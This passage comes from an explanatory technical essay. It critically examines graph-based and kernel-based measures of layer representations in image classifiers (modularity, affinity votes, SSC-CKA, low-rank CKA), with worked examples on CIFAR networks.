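A score of 0.57 for a perfect graph looks odd, but no graph can reach 1. When all the edge weight lies within classes, Q is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. That sum is smallest when K classes have equal shares of 1/K, so the highest possible value is

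$$1 - K \cdot \frac{1}{K^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The maximum score is 0.67 for three classes, 0.9 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The seven-image example falls short of 0.67 because class A has more than half the weight.

Kehagias and Pitsoulis (2012), in *Bad Communities with High Modularity*, write that when one searches for the best grouping, the within-group share in the formula favours few groups, while the expected share favours many groups of equal size. Class labels fix the grouping in advance, but the number of classes still affects Q. If 60% of the edge weight lies within equally weighted classes, Q is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100.

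The ceiling can also differ between two layers with the same images. If one of ten classes has half the edge weight and the other nine divide the rest equally, a perfect graph scores only 0.72. Long activation vectors can cause such an imbalance because they produce heavy edges, and τ can cause one too. In the seven-image example, none of the graphs contains a wrong edge, but Q rises from 0.57 for the exact problem to 0.61 at τ = 10 and 0.62 at τ = 2, then drops to 0 at τ = 1, where B1–B2 is the only edge left and so one class has all the weight.

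Dividing Q by its maximum for the given shares, 1 − Σa_g², removes the problem. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) identifies the result as Newman's assortativity coefficient, which is 1 when all edges stay within groups and 0 when they do so as often as expected by chance. The first three graphs in the example all score 1. The last gives 0/0, which is reasonable for a graph with one edge. Saini and colleagues report plain modularity, so a small difference between two of their layers could come from class balance.

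### Groups other than the classes

Newman designed modularity for finding groups in a network by trying many divisions and keeping the one with the highest Q. Saini and colleagues instead use the class labels as a fixed division. A low score then means that the edges don't group the activations by class, though they may group them in some other way.

The earlier graph of two cats and two trucks, with a weak edge between B and C, scores 0.45 by class, out of a possible 0.5. If A and C have blue backgrounds and B and D have green ones, the same graph scores −0.5 by background. A graph from an early layer could well score high by background and low by class.

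Scoring with class labels can also miss coarse groups. If a layer separates the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 perfectly from the four vehicle classes, but mixes the classes evenly within each group, only 20% of the edge weight lies within classes, and Q is 0.1. With the two labels "animal" and "vehicle", the same graph scores 0.48, the maximum for groups of those sizes. On CIFAR-100, the 20 superclasses would make it easy to check for coarse groups.

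Newman's algorithm works without labels. It finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries wᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m, and splits the nodes by the sign of their entries. If no eigenvalue is positive, it does not split the network. Each row of the matrix sums to zero, so the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. Any eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is orthogonal to the constant vector and so must have entries of both signs, whereas the leading eigenvector of W has the same sign everywhere in a connected graph. On a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, the algorithm recovered exactly the two factions into which the club later split. Running it on a shallow layer's graph would help distinguish a layer with no groups from one whose groups aren't the classes.

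Modularity also does not measure whether the images in a class form one connected group. A graph that joins the images of each class only in isolated pairs still gets the maximum score if the classes have equal weight.

### Modularity over depth and training

Saini and colleagues measured modularity while training a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100. They trained for 100 epochs, dividing the learning rate by five after every 30. At each epoch, they built SSC graphs from the outputs of the network's blocks, not from every convolutional layer, so the curves can show in which block modularity rises but not in which layer.

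On both datasets, modularity was higher in deeper layers and levelled off sooner during training in earlier layers. Saini and colleagues describe the second pattern as consistent across architectures. They conclude that early layers put images of different classes in the same subspace, while deeper layers tend to move the classes into disjoint subspaces.

The rise with depth is evidence about the graph's edges, but inferring disjoint subspaces from it needs more support, because compact clusters would produce the same rise. The fixed τ also complicates the interpretation, because activation lengths differ between layers and can change during training.

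In *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (2021), Lu, Yang and colleagues avoided the scale problem by building a different graph, in which they linked each image to the three others with the highest cosine similarity in the layer and used the cosine as the edge weight. Cosines ignore length, so multiplying a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change the graph. They tested VGGs with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 152, using 500 test images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, and repeated each measurement five times.

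Modularity again tended to rise with depth. In a VGG16 and a ResNet18 with random weights it stayed nearly constant from layer to layer, so training produced the rise. Replacing cosines with Pearson correlations, which subtract each vector's mean first, gave almost the same curves, so the trend can't be explained by a positive offset common to all neurons after a ReLU. Varying the number of neighbours between 3 and 11 made little difference. With 100 to 400 neighbours the scores were lower but still rose with depth. They had to be lower because an image in a sample of 500 has only about 49 others of its class, so at least half of its neighbours must come from other classes.

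This makes the depth trend in the 2021 paper much more credible. It also means the trend doesn't depend on sparse coding or subspaces.

Early layers may level off sooner in training because they learn quickly, or only because their class structure has little to gain from training. Lu and colleagues' measurements raise the second possibility. Over the first 30 epochs of training a VGG16 and a ResNet18, modularity barely changed in the shallow layers, while in the deep layers it rose roughly in proportion to accuracy. A curve that starts near its final value levels off at once, however quickly the layer learns. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to report each layer's total change in modularity next to the epoch by which 90% of that change had happened.

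In the larger networks, the modularity curves had flat stretches and dips, mostly where the network was large for its dataset. Lu and colleagues removed the layers where modularity stayed flat or fell, then trained the shortened networks further. VGG19 performed about as well on CIFAR-10 with up to six layers removed. A shortened ResNet56 needed 60% fewer arithmetic operations and reached 93.38% accuracy, compared with 93.27% for the original. In a VGG11, removing a layer that raised modularity by 0.16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.57 points, and removing one that raised it by 0.26 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.11 points. A rise in modularity therefore seems to mark layers that matter for the task, although the extra training lets the remaining layers partly compensate for the removed ones, and this comparison covers only a handful of layers.

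### The affinity vote

The second score in the 2021 paper uses the graph of the final convolutional layer. For image i and class k, add up the weights of the edges from i to all images of the class:

$$v_i(k) = \sum_{j:\, c_j = k} w_{ij}.$$

The vote assigns image i to the class with the largest total. Because SSC sets the diagonal of C to zero, an image's own label never counts towards its result. In the seven-image example, the vote assigns every image to its correct class.

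Saini and colleagues compared the vote with the true labels and the network's predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Network | Vote accuracy | Network accuracy | Agreement | Points of error with the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 2.5 to 3.35 of 4.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 96.1% | 97% | 1.6 to 2.75 of 3.9 |
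| ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 2.9 to 4.05 of 5.2 |

Agreement is the share of images for which the vote and the network give the same label, right or wrong. For ResNet-34, both have an accuracy of 95.8%, which is a coincidence according to the paper. They can therefore both be right on at most 95.8% of the images. They agree on 98.3%, so they give the same wrong label on at least 2.5%. If the test set has its usual 10,000 images, that is at least 250 of the network's 420 errors.

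If the share of images that the vote and the network both label correctly is x points lower, the share to which they give the same wrong label rises to 2.5 + x points. The vote is then also right on x points of images that the network gets wrong. Both groups are part of the network's 4.2 points of error, so 2.5 + 2x ≤ 4.2. Thus x is at most 0.85, and the upper limit on shared errors is 3.35 points. The vote therefore repeats between 60% and 80% of ResNet-34's mistakes.

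These shared mistakes are the informative part of the 98.3% agreement, because two classifiers that are each right 95.8% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on about 92% of images. But some images are hard for any classifier, which could also explain shared mistakes. The network, the vote and a second network trained separately may all label a blurred cat as a dog. A useful control would be to compare ResNet-34's predictions with a vote based on ResNet-18's activations. Only agreement above the level in that comparison would be specific to ResNet-34's own layer.

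The vote labels each test image using the true labels of up to 9,999 other test images, while the network uses no test labels, so their accuracies should be compared with care. SSC builds the graph without labels, but the vote is a supervised classifier. The paper calls the vote's labels "competitive" with those of the classification layers, which is fair as a description of the layer's geometry. A fairer comparison would reconstruct each test image from training images and use only their labels.

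ResNet-50 is the exception in the table. Its vote is 4.2 points less accurate than the network's own predictions, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is the width of its final stage, which outputs 2,048 channels, four times as many as in the other two networks. With the same average activation and the same τ, the extra width makes SSC reconstruct each vector more closely, which can shift weight to other classes. Repeating the vote with activation vectors scaled to length 1 would test this.

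The high agreement does not establish that the network moves classes into disjoint parts of the space, though Saini and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A class needs only the largest of ten totals to win the vote. If each image has 20% of its edge weight in its own class and about 8.9% in each of the other nine, the vote is right for every image, even though 80% of the weight connects different classes and modularity is 0.1. The share of weight within classes at this layer would be a much better test than vote accuracy.

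### The cat among the birds

Saini and colleagues examined images that a ResNet-36 misclassified with high confidence. One is the cat described earlier, which the network classified as a bird with a softmax score (its output number for that class) of 0.97. The cat's edges to birds had a larger total weight than its edges to any other class, so the vote also labels it a bird.

The eight strongest neighbours, in descending order, were an airplane, a cat, two birds, another airplane and three more birds. Copying the strongest neighbour's label would have given "airplane". The second-strongest neighbour, the cat, had the correct label. The answer "bird" appears only after adding up many edges.

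Seven of the eight neighbours show things that fly. Perhaps the cat's background resembles a sky, or its outline resembles wings. The neighbours are useful because they suggest explanations to test, for instance by pasting the cat onto a different background and running the network again. A single image, chosen because the network misclassified it with high confidence, can't show how often such explanations would be right.

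Lu and colleagues tested adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They used six attack methods on a VGG16 and a ResNet18, and kept 500 successful examples from each. The modularity curves peaked lower than for normal images. If the scores used the true labels, a lower peak would be expected for images that, like the cat, lie among members of the wrong class.

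### Sparse codes and nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier is the obvious baseline for the vote. It finds the k images whose activation vectors are closest to a given image's, by distance or by cosine, and picks their most common label. For 10,000 images in a 512-neuron layer, computing the cosines takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, compared with roughly 10¹⁴ for a hundred passes of ADMM. The 2021 paper gives no nearest-neighbour accuracy for the same activations, so its table can't show whether the sparse coefficients improve on nearest neighbours.

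Sparsity probably adds little in the final convolutional layer, where the classes may be close to compact clusters. It should help most where classes are spread along subspaces that pass near one another. In the earlier example of the floor and the wall, the floor point a has a cosine of 0.96 with the wall point b but only 0.65 and 0.41 with the floor points p and q, so the nearest neighbour gives the wrong class, while SSC gives the right one. Comparing the two methods at every layer would show whether real activations are ever arranged this way. If the sparse vote did clearly better in some middle layer, that would be evidence for subspaces.

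The closest available evidence comes from the 2025 study by Saini and colleagues, which used low-rank coefficients in place of sparse ones. It compared three ways of labelling an image:

- **Coefficient vote:** add up the low-rank coefficients by class, following the 2021 method.
- **Class residual:** reconstruct the image using only the part of its combination that comes from one class, and choose the class that leaves the smallest error.
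- **Dot-product vote:** add up the plain inner products with the images of each class.

The class residual accounts for coefficients that cancel. Suppose an image has a coefficient of 0.9 on another image of its class and coefficients of 0.6 and −0.6 on two nearly identical truck images. A vote based on absolute values favors the truck class by 1.2 to 0.9, though the two truck images together contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

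For each of five networks, the study computed the Pearson correlation across layers between each method's accuracy and that of a linear classifier trained on the same layer. The table gives the range of these correlations over the five networks.

| Networks and data | Coefficient vote | Class residual | Dot-product vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-10, half the data randomly labelled | 0.90–0.96 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 |
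| ResNets, CIFAR-100, half the data randomly labelled | 0.89–0.93 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Fully connected networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Fully connected networks, CIFAR-100 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Fully connected networks, Mini ImageNet | 0.86–0.91 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.56–0.66 |

Voting with self-expression coefficients usually did better than voting with dot products, most clearly on Mini ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. But on CIFAR-100, voting with dot products did as well or better in all five fully connected networks.

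The dot-product vote is also a weak baseline. The sum of an image's inner products with all members of a class equals its inner product with the sum of their vectors, so the vote compares the image with each class's average direction and gives no special role to near neighbours. Outperforming it doesn't show that self-expression would outperform a nearest-neighbour classifier. Also, none of the three methods uses sparse coefficients.

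Low-rank self-expression also lets an image help represent itself, which SSC prevents by fixing the diagonal of its coefficient matrix at zero. The study's formulas for the class residual and the dot-product vote sum over all members of a class, including the image being labelled, so the image's true label leaks into its own result unless the code leaves that image out. In pure noise with 10,000 images, ten classes and 512 retained components, an image's coefficient on itself averages 0.05, and a vote with absolute coefficients would be right about 40% of the time instead of 10%. The effect grows with the number of components, which varies by layer, so it could distort comparisons between layers.

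### Agreement and explanation

A trained classifier processes each test image on its own, so the cat's bird neighbours in the graph don't affect the network's output. Suppose the vote and the network both label the cat "bird". Deleting every bird from the test set would change the graph and the vote, but the network would still output "bird" with a score of 0.97.

The prediction can also change while the graph stays the same. If we swap the output layer's weights for "bird" and "truck", the network classifies the cat as a truck instead of a bird. The hidden activations stay the same, so the graph and the vote do too. The graph of a hidden layer can't determine the prediction, because the prediction also depends on the layers that follow.

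High agreement at the final convolutional layer is nonetheless easy to explain. If the activations come from after the last ReLU, only averaging and one linear layer remain. Call their combined effect A, with constants b, so that the ten class scores of image i before the softmax are zᵢ = Axᵢ + b. Substituting the SSC reconstruction, with error eᵢ, gives

$$z_i = b + \sum_j c_{ji}\,(z_j - b) + A e_i.$$

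Because the last step is linear, the image's class scores are the same combination of its neighbours' scores, apart from the error and the constants. The network classifies most of those neighbours correctly, so when the coefficients are mostly positive and the error is small, the class with the most weight will usually also have the highest score. Much of the agreement therefore follows from this linearity.

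The same equation shows why an image with neighbours from several classes can still get a confident prediction. Suppose its activation vector is 0.6 times a bird's plus 0.3 times an airplane's and 0.1 times a cat's, and each neighbour scores 12 for its own class and 0 for the others. If b is zero and there is no error, the image scores 7.2 for bird, 3.6 for airplane and 1.2 for cat. The softmax then gives "bird" a probability of 97%, although its share of the affinity is only 60%.

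For this reason, affinity shares are also a doubtful guide to how close an image is to the border between two classes, a use that Saini and colleagues propose in their conclusion. The shares depend on which other images are in the test set, so doubling the number of airplanes could change them without moving the border, which depends only on the network's weights. The distance to the border is easy to compute at this layer. It is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their rows of A. Finding out which features the prediction depends on requires changing the image or the activations and running the network again, as ablation experiments do.

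## Comparing layers through their graphs

The graphs of two layers can have the same modularity even if they share no edges. Saini and colleagues therefore also compared the graphs directly in 2021, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two image-by-image matrices. A high score means that two layers relate the images to one another in much the same way, whether or not either layer separates the classes.

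### Centered kernel alignment

Let K and L be N-by-N matrices that describe the same N images at two layers. In linear CKA, the usual version, they contain the inner products of the activation vectors, so K = XᵀX for one layer and L = YᵀY for the other. Both matrices have one row and one column per image, so CKA can compare them even if X has 32,768 rows and Y has 512, and the neurons of the two layers can't be paired up.

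CKA first centers both matrices. Let H = I − **11**ᵀ/N, where **1** is a column of N ones. HKH takes each entry of K, subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds the average of the whole matrix. For inner products, this is the same as subtracting the layer's average activation vector from every image. Call the centered matrices K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies their corresponding entries, adds up the products and divides by (N − 1)². CKA instead divides the sum by the sizes of the two matrices:

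$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices, each treated as one long vector.

Suppose one layer has two neurons and outputs (1, 0) for two cats and (0, 1) for two trucks. Another layer has one neuron, which outputs 1 for the cats and 0 for the trucks. Both layers distinguish the cats from the trucks, but the cosine between the raw matrices K and L is only 0.71, because L is zero for the pair of trucks and K is not. Centering makes the two matrices proportional, so CKA is 1.

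Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Rotating a layer's activation space or rescaling all its activations equally leaves linear CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. To test the measure, they trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best method based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA-based methods are much less sensitive to how far the activations extend in each direction.

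### Sparse graphs in place of inner products

Saini and colleagues replaced K and L with the two layers' affinity graphs W and called the result SSC-CKA. K and L contain an inner product for every pair of images, but most entries of W are zero, so the score depends on whether the same edges appear in both graphs.

Suppose two layers both have perfect graphs of ten classes with 1,000 images each, and every image has edges of weight 1 to ten random classmates. If the choices of classmates are unrelated, only about one edge in a hundred occurs in both graphs, and their CKA is about 0.01. Both layers separate the classes perfectly, yet SSC-CKA rates them as almost completely different. (Real layers would probably agree on more edges, because some images of a class are more alike than others.)

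Conversely, two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if every edge joins images of different classes. In the four-image example, this happens when both layers link each cat to the truck with the same background. If one layer instead links the images by class and the other by background, CKA is −1/3. Unlike linear CKA, this CKA can be negative because W has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and some of them are negative.

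SSC-CKA also lacks linear CKA's invariance to scale, because shrinking a layer's activations acts like lowering τ. In the seven-image example at τ = 10, dividing the activations by 3.2 removes edges. The graphs before and after have a CKA of 0.66, while linear CKA between the original and scaled activations is exactly 1. CKA cancels out the total edge weight, but scale still affects which edges exist. Two layers can therefore have low SSC-CKA only because their activations differ in length.

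The zero diagonal of W does help in one way, by keeping the scores of unrelated SSC graphs close to zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the standard estimate of HSIC can inflate similarity in finite samples. For two layers of d neurons with independent random activations, linear CKA over N images is about d/(N + d), which is 0.34 for 512 neurons and 1,000 images. The excess comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, which contain each image's large inner product with itself.

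### How early each layer settles

Saini and colleagues first used SSC-CKA to follow training. At every epoch, they compared the graph of each DenseNet-121 block with that block's graph after the last epoch, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shallow blocks reached their final graphs earlier than deep ones. The similarity also jumped whenever the learning rate dropped, most visibly in the deep blocks.

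Every curve has to end at 1 because the last point compares a graph with itself, so only the order and speed in which the layers approach 1 are informative. According to the paper, linear CKA showed a "much cleaner" progression from shallow to deep, with all layers approaching their final state faster. The graphs may pick up late changes that inner products miss. But a sparse graph can also change when the activations barely do, for instance if an image has two almost equally useful neighbours and the weight moves from one to the other. Changes in activation length during training would add to the effect. Comparing two runs that start from the same late epoch but use different batches of images would show how much the graphs vary without any real learning.

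The paper attributes the jumps to the optimizer escaping from saddle points and poor local minima. The curves also fit a simpler explanation, that a large learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating and a smaller one lets them settle.

### Blocks of similar layers

For the architecture experiments, Saini and colleagues computed SSC-CKA between all pairs of convolutional layers in a network and drew the scores as a heatmap. A square block along the diagonal represents a run of consecutive layers with similar graphs. All the networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10.

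| What varied | Networks | Accuracy | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | VGG-11, 16, 24, 29 | 92, 94, 93, 62% | Mostly distinct layers in VGG-11; growing blocks in the deeper networks |
| Depth | ResNet-36, 53, 104 | 94, 94, 93% | Blocks with a checkerboard inside |
| Width | Wide ResNet-64 at 2, 6 and 10 times the standard width | 95, 95, 96% | Three separate blocks at every width |
| Training time | Wide ResNet-28 at twice the standard width, after 1, 31, 61 and 100 epochs | 35, 84, 91, 95% | One block over the first two-thirds, later replaced by smaller ones |
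| Training data | ResNet-36 with 5, 50 and 100% of the images | 56, 92, 94% | Two large blocks in the first half at 5%, which break up with more data |

The checkerboard comes from ResNet's shortcuts, which give the outputs of successive blocks a large part in common. A layer inside a block lacks that part, so each layer resembles the one two layers later. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with linear CKA in a ResNet-62. They also found that layers with the same grid size are more similar to one another. This may explain the three blocks in the Wide ResNets, which have three grid sizes.

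The width results contradict *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, which used linear CKA and found that block structure became much more prominent as networks got wider. In the 2021 heatmaps it hardly changed. One possible reason is that the two measures give different weight to the few images with very long activation vectors, which the same three researchers later found behind such blocks. If an image's vector is ten times as long as the others, its diagonal entry in the linear kernel is a hundred times as large, but its edge in W to a parallel vector of ordinary length grows only from 2 to about 10. Linear CKA could therefore mostly reflect a handful of images, while SSC-CKA reflects more of the rest. The two studies also used different networks, so only running both measures on the same ones would settle the matter.

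Saini and colleagues attribute the blocks to spare capacity. They argue that a network that is large relative to its data has layers it doesn't need, and that these layers end up with similar graphs. The experiment with 5% of the data fits this explanation well. The ResNet-36 had only 2,500 training images, and they trained it until its accuracy stopped improving.

The experiment on training time fits that explanation less well. A Wide ResNet-28 had a huge block after one epoch, and the block broke up with further training even though the architecture and data stayed the same. A more general explanation may be that blocks appear wherever layers barely change the relations between images, whether because the network doesn't need those layers, training has only begun, or training has failed. The heatmaps don't distinguish these cases. The paper also gives no numerical score for the blocks,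 so their growth is judged by eye.

### Why VGG-29 failed

VGG-29 reached only 62% accuracy, compared with 93% for VGG-24, although it trained for 160 epochs instead of 100. Saini and colleagues call this drop "symptomatic of overfitting", which means that a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. But the paper doesn't give VGG-29's training accuracy. If it was close to 100%, the network overfitted, but if it was also near 62%, the network never learned its training images well.

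The second possibility seems more likely. Very deep plain networks are hard to train. He and colleagues designed ResNet because adding layers to such networks raised the training error too. ResNet-104 has more than three times as many layers as VGG-29 and reached 93% on the same data, so depth alone doesn't make a network overfit CIFAR-10. A loss of 31 points from five extra layers also looks more like a failed training run than the gradual effect of excess capacity.

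Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the layers of a small convolutional network. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but larger multiples reduced it. At eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped rising before the halfway point of the network. This confirms that the later layers added little, but doesn't explain why. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) likewise treats high CKA among late layers as a sign of limited further refinement, but warns that it doesn't prove the layers copy their input.

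### Low-rank self-expression

In their 2025 study, Saini and colleagues replaced the sparse coefficients with low-rank ones. The exact problem is

$$\min_C \; \mathrm{rank}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC,$$

where the rank of C is its number of independent columns. A singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ gives the answer directly. It splits the activations into components, each with a right singular vector v, which has one number per image, and a singular value σ, which measures how strongly the component is present. Put the right singular vectors with nonzero singular values side by side in a matrix V₁. The solution is then C = V₁V₁ᵀ, with no need for an iterative solver.

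In the seven-image example, low-rank self-expression writes A1 as 0.75 · A1 − 0.25 · A2 + 0.354 · A3. Every image of the class, including A1 itself, has a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients between classes are still zero here.

The version for noisy data is

$$\min_C \; \|C\|_* + \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|X - XC\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C = C^\top,$$

where the nuclear norm ‖C‖₊, written with a star in the formula, is the sum of C's singular values. The problem splits into one small problem per component. Giving a component the weight w costs w + (τσ²/2)(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1 − 1/(τσ²). If σ is at most 1/√τ, the best weight is zero and the component drops out. The study normally kept the components that explain 80% of a layer's variance.

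Linear CKA has a similar form. For centered activations, let λ = σ² be the strength of each component. Linear CKA and the exact low-rank version, with r₁ and r₂ components, are then

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \langle v^X_i, v^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_{i,j} \langle v^X_i, v^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}.$$

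Linear CKA gives strong components much more influence than weak ones, while low-rank CKA counts all retained components equally. Suppose two layers each have one component of strength 10 and ten of strength 1, and they share only the strong one. Linear CKA is 100/110, or 0.91. The 80% rule keeps the strong component and six weak ones, so low-rank CKA is 1/7, or 0.14.

The exact version weights components equally, but the experiments use the noisy version, in which a component's weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the threshold for σ² is at the 80% cutoff, a component with σ² at twice the threshold has a weight of 0.5, and one at a hundred times the threshold has a weight of 0.99. These weights are still far more even than those in linear CKA.

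When both layers keep the same number of components, exact low-rank CKA is identical to a form of SVCCA, an older method that drops weak components and then applies CCA. In a test by Kornblith and colleagues, SVCCA with a 99% cutoff found the corresponding layer only 15.1% of the time. They also tried a range of other cutoffs, and none revealed the layer structure. The low-rank measure may do better because of its uneven weights, but it would need to pass the same test to show this.

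### Sensitivity to weaker components

The argument for the low-rank measure depends on a weakness of linear CKA. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the typical difference between two networks with different random starting weights. Linear CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations (a linear probe) had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

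Saini and colleagues adapted this test to the last five layers of ResNet-20s, using five networks for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100. In one version, they started with the strongest component and added others until they had half of all the components. In the other, they started with the strongest 80% and deleted the weaker ones until 30% were left. At each step, they measured the CKA with the original layer and the change in probe accuracy. A correlation near −1 means that CKA falls as the change in probe accuracy grows. The table gives the range of the average correlations over the five networks.

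| Test | Data | Low-rank CKA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding strong components | CIFAR-10 | −0.88 to −0.90 | −0.95 to −0.97 |
| Adding strong components | CIFAR-100 | −0.98 to −0.99 | −0.84 to −0.85 |
| Deleting weaker components | CIFAR-10 | −0.93 to −0.95 | −0.44 to −0.62 |
| Deleting weaker components | CIFAR-100 | −0.94 to −0.96 | −0.53 to −0.57 |

Low-rank CKA tracks the deletions better than linear CKA. The averages for linear CKA don't show how much its correlations varied between layers. Their standard deviation across the five layers of a network was between 0.45 and 0.80. In nine of the ten networks, this spread is too large for all five correlations to have been negative, so at least one was positive.

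An example suggests why. Suppose a layer has 64 components with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping the strongest 19 components instead of the strongest 51 lowers linear CKA with the full layer only from 0.999 to 0.989, so small numerical errors could easily matter. The same change lowers exact low-rank CKA with the 80% rule from 0.92 to 0.63.

Part of that drop is an artefact, though. The 25 strongest components hold 80% of the full layer's variance, so its low-rank matrix leaves out the other 39. Deleting those 39 still changes the score, because the truncated layer has less total variance, and fewer components are enough to reach 80% of it. Keeping the same number of components for both the full and truncated layers would show how much of the sensitivity remains.

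A more sensitive measure can also respond more to differences that don't matter, such as random starting weights. Ding and colleagues found that a weighted form of CCA detected deletions much earlier than linear CKA, when about 55% of the components had been deleted. But it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Saini and colleagues tested only the response to deleted components, and left out the other half of the original comparison, which tests whether a measure ignores differences that don't matter.

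### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

The 2025 study also reports that self-expression becomes more concentrated within classes in deeper layers. It reports that the class residual, which is used to pick the class that best reconstructs an image, closely follows linear-probe accuracy across layers. Since both usually rise with depth, some correlation is almost guaranteed. Comparing the changes between neighbouring layers would be a harder test.

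For ResNets, the correlation stayed high when half the training data had random labels. For fully connected networks it dropped, and the advantage over plain inner products shrank with it:

| Fully connected networks | Class residual, correct labels | Class residual, noisy labels | Dot-product vote, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.61–0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.54–0.71 | 0.51–0.62 |
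| Mini ImageNet | 0.81–0.84 | 0.51–0.57 | 0.51–0.58 |

A network can only fit random labels by memorizing the images. Saini and colleagues used low-rank CKA to compare ResNets trained on random labels with normally trained ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that their layers were similar except for the last few. The class residual had about the same accuracy in both kinds of network until those last layers. The main differences were also in the last layers when measured with linear CKA.

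The networks differed in their training recipes as well as their labels. The normal ones trained for 164 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001 and two sudden drops in the learning rate. The ones with noisy labels trained for 200 epochs with five times the weight decay and a gradually falling learning rate. Weight decay shrinks weights in every layer, so it could have changed the activations too. The similarity of the early layers is still convincing because it held under both recipes. But the recipe could partly explain the difference in the last layers, and training both networks the same way would remove that doubt.

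Replacing ReLU exposed a limit of the method. In rational networks, each neuron applies a ratio of two polynomials instead. The study trained ResNet-20s of both types on CIFAR-10:

| Activation function | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90.6–93% | 64–68.2% |
| Rational | 87.6–89% | 43.2–48.6% |

Training with noisy labels lowered the rational networks' accuracy by about 42 points on average, compared with 26 for the ReLU networks. But neither low-rank nor linear CKA showed meaningful differences between the rational networks trained with clean labels and those trained with noisy ones. Saini and colleagues present this as a limit of tools for detecting linear structure. This result is also the best experimental example of similar matrices in networks that classify very differently.

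### Training for subspaces

Saini and colleagues tested whether ordinary training creates subspaces by comparing it with maximal coding rate reduction, an objective designed to create them. This objective rewards a network for giving different classes uncorrelated subspaces and for making each class fill as much of its own subspace as possible. The researchers trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with this objective and with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

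Large parts of the networks were very similar under both objectives, with meaningful differences only in the late layers. Even the final layers of the cross-entropy networks resembled layers of the coding-rate networks. Saini and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training also produces self-expressive structure grouped by class.

That conclusion is reasonable for the grouping by class. It is weaker for extended subspaces, because both networks learn the same labels and the labels alone can create similarity. Suppose each of the ten classes in a cross-entropy layer has collapsed to a single point, leaving no variation within classes, while each class in the other layer has a fixed offset plus three directions of variation. Exact low-rank CKA between the two layers is still 0.48. Subtracting the class averages from both layers before comparing them would be more informative.

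### Criticism of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that it is often easy to change a CKA value without substantially changing how a network behaves. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that they could give several layers CKA scores chosen in advance with almost no effect on the network's function.

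Replacing the kernel with a graph doesn't prevent this. Suppose we add a neuron to a hidden layer and set all its outgoing weights to zero, so that it can't affect any prediction. Suppose also that it outputs a huge number for images with a blue background and zero for the others. Linear CKA then mostly measures whether another layer also distinguishes blue backgrounds. The low-rank version has the same problem, because the new neuron accounts for more than 80% of the variance and the cutoff discards everything else. SSC has to reproduce the neuron's output too, so it builds each blue-background image mainly from other blue-background images. All three measures use only the activations and ignore what later layers do with them.

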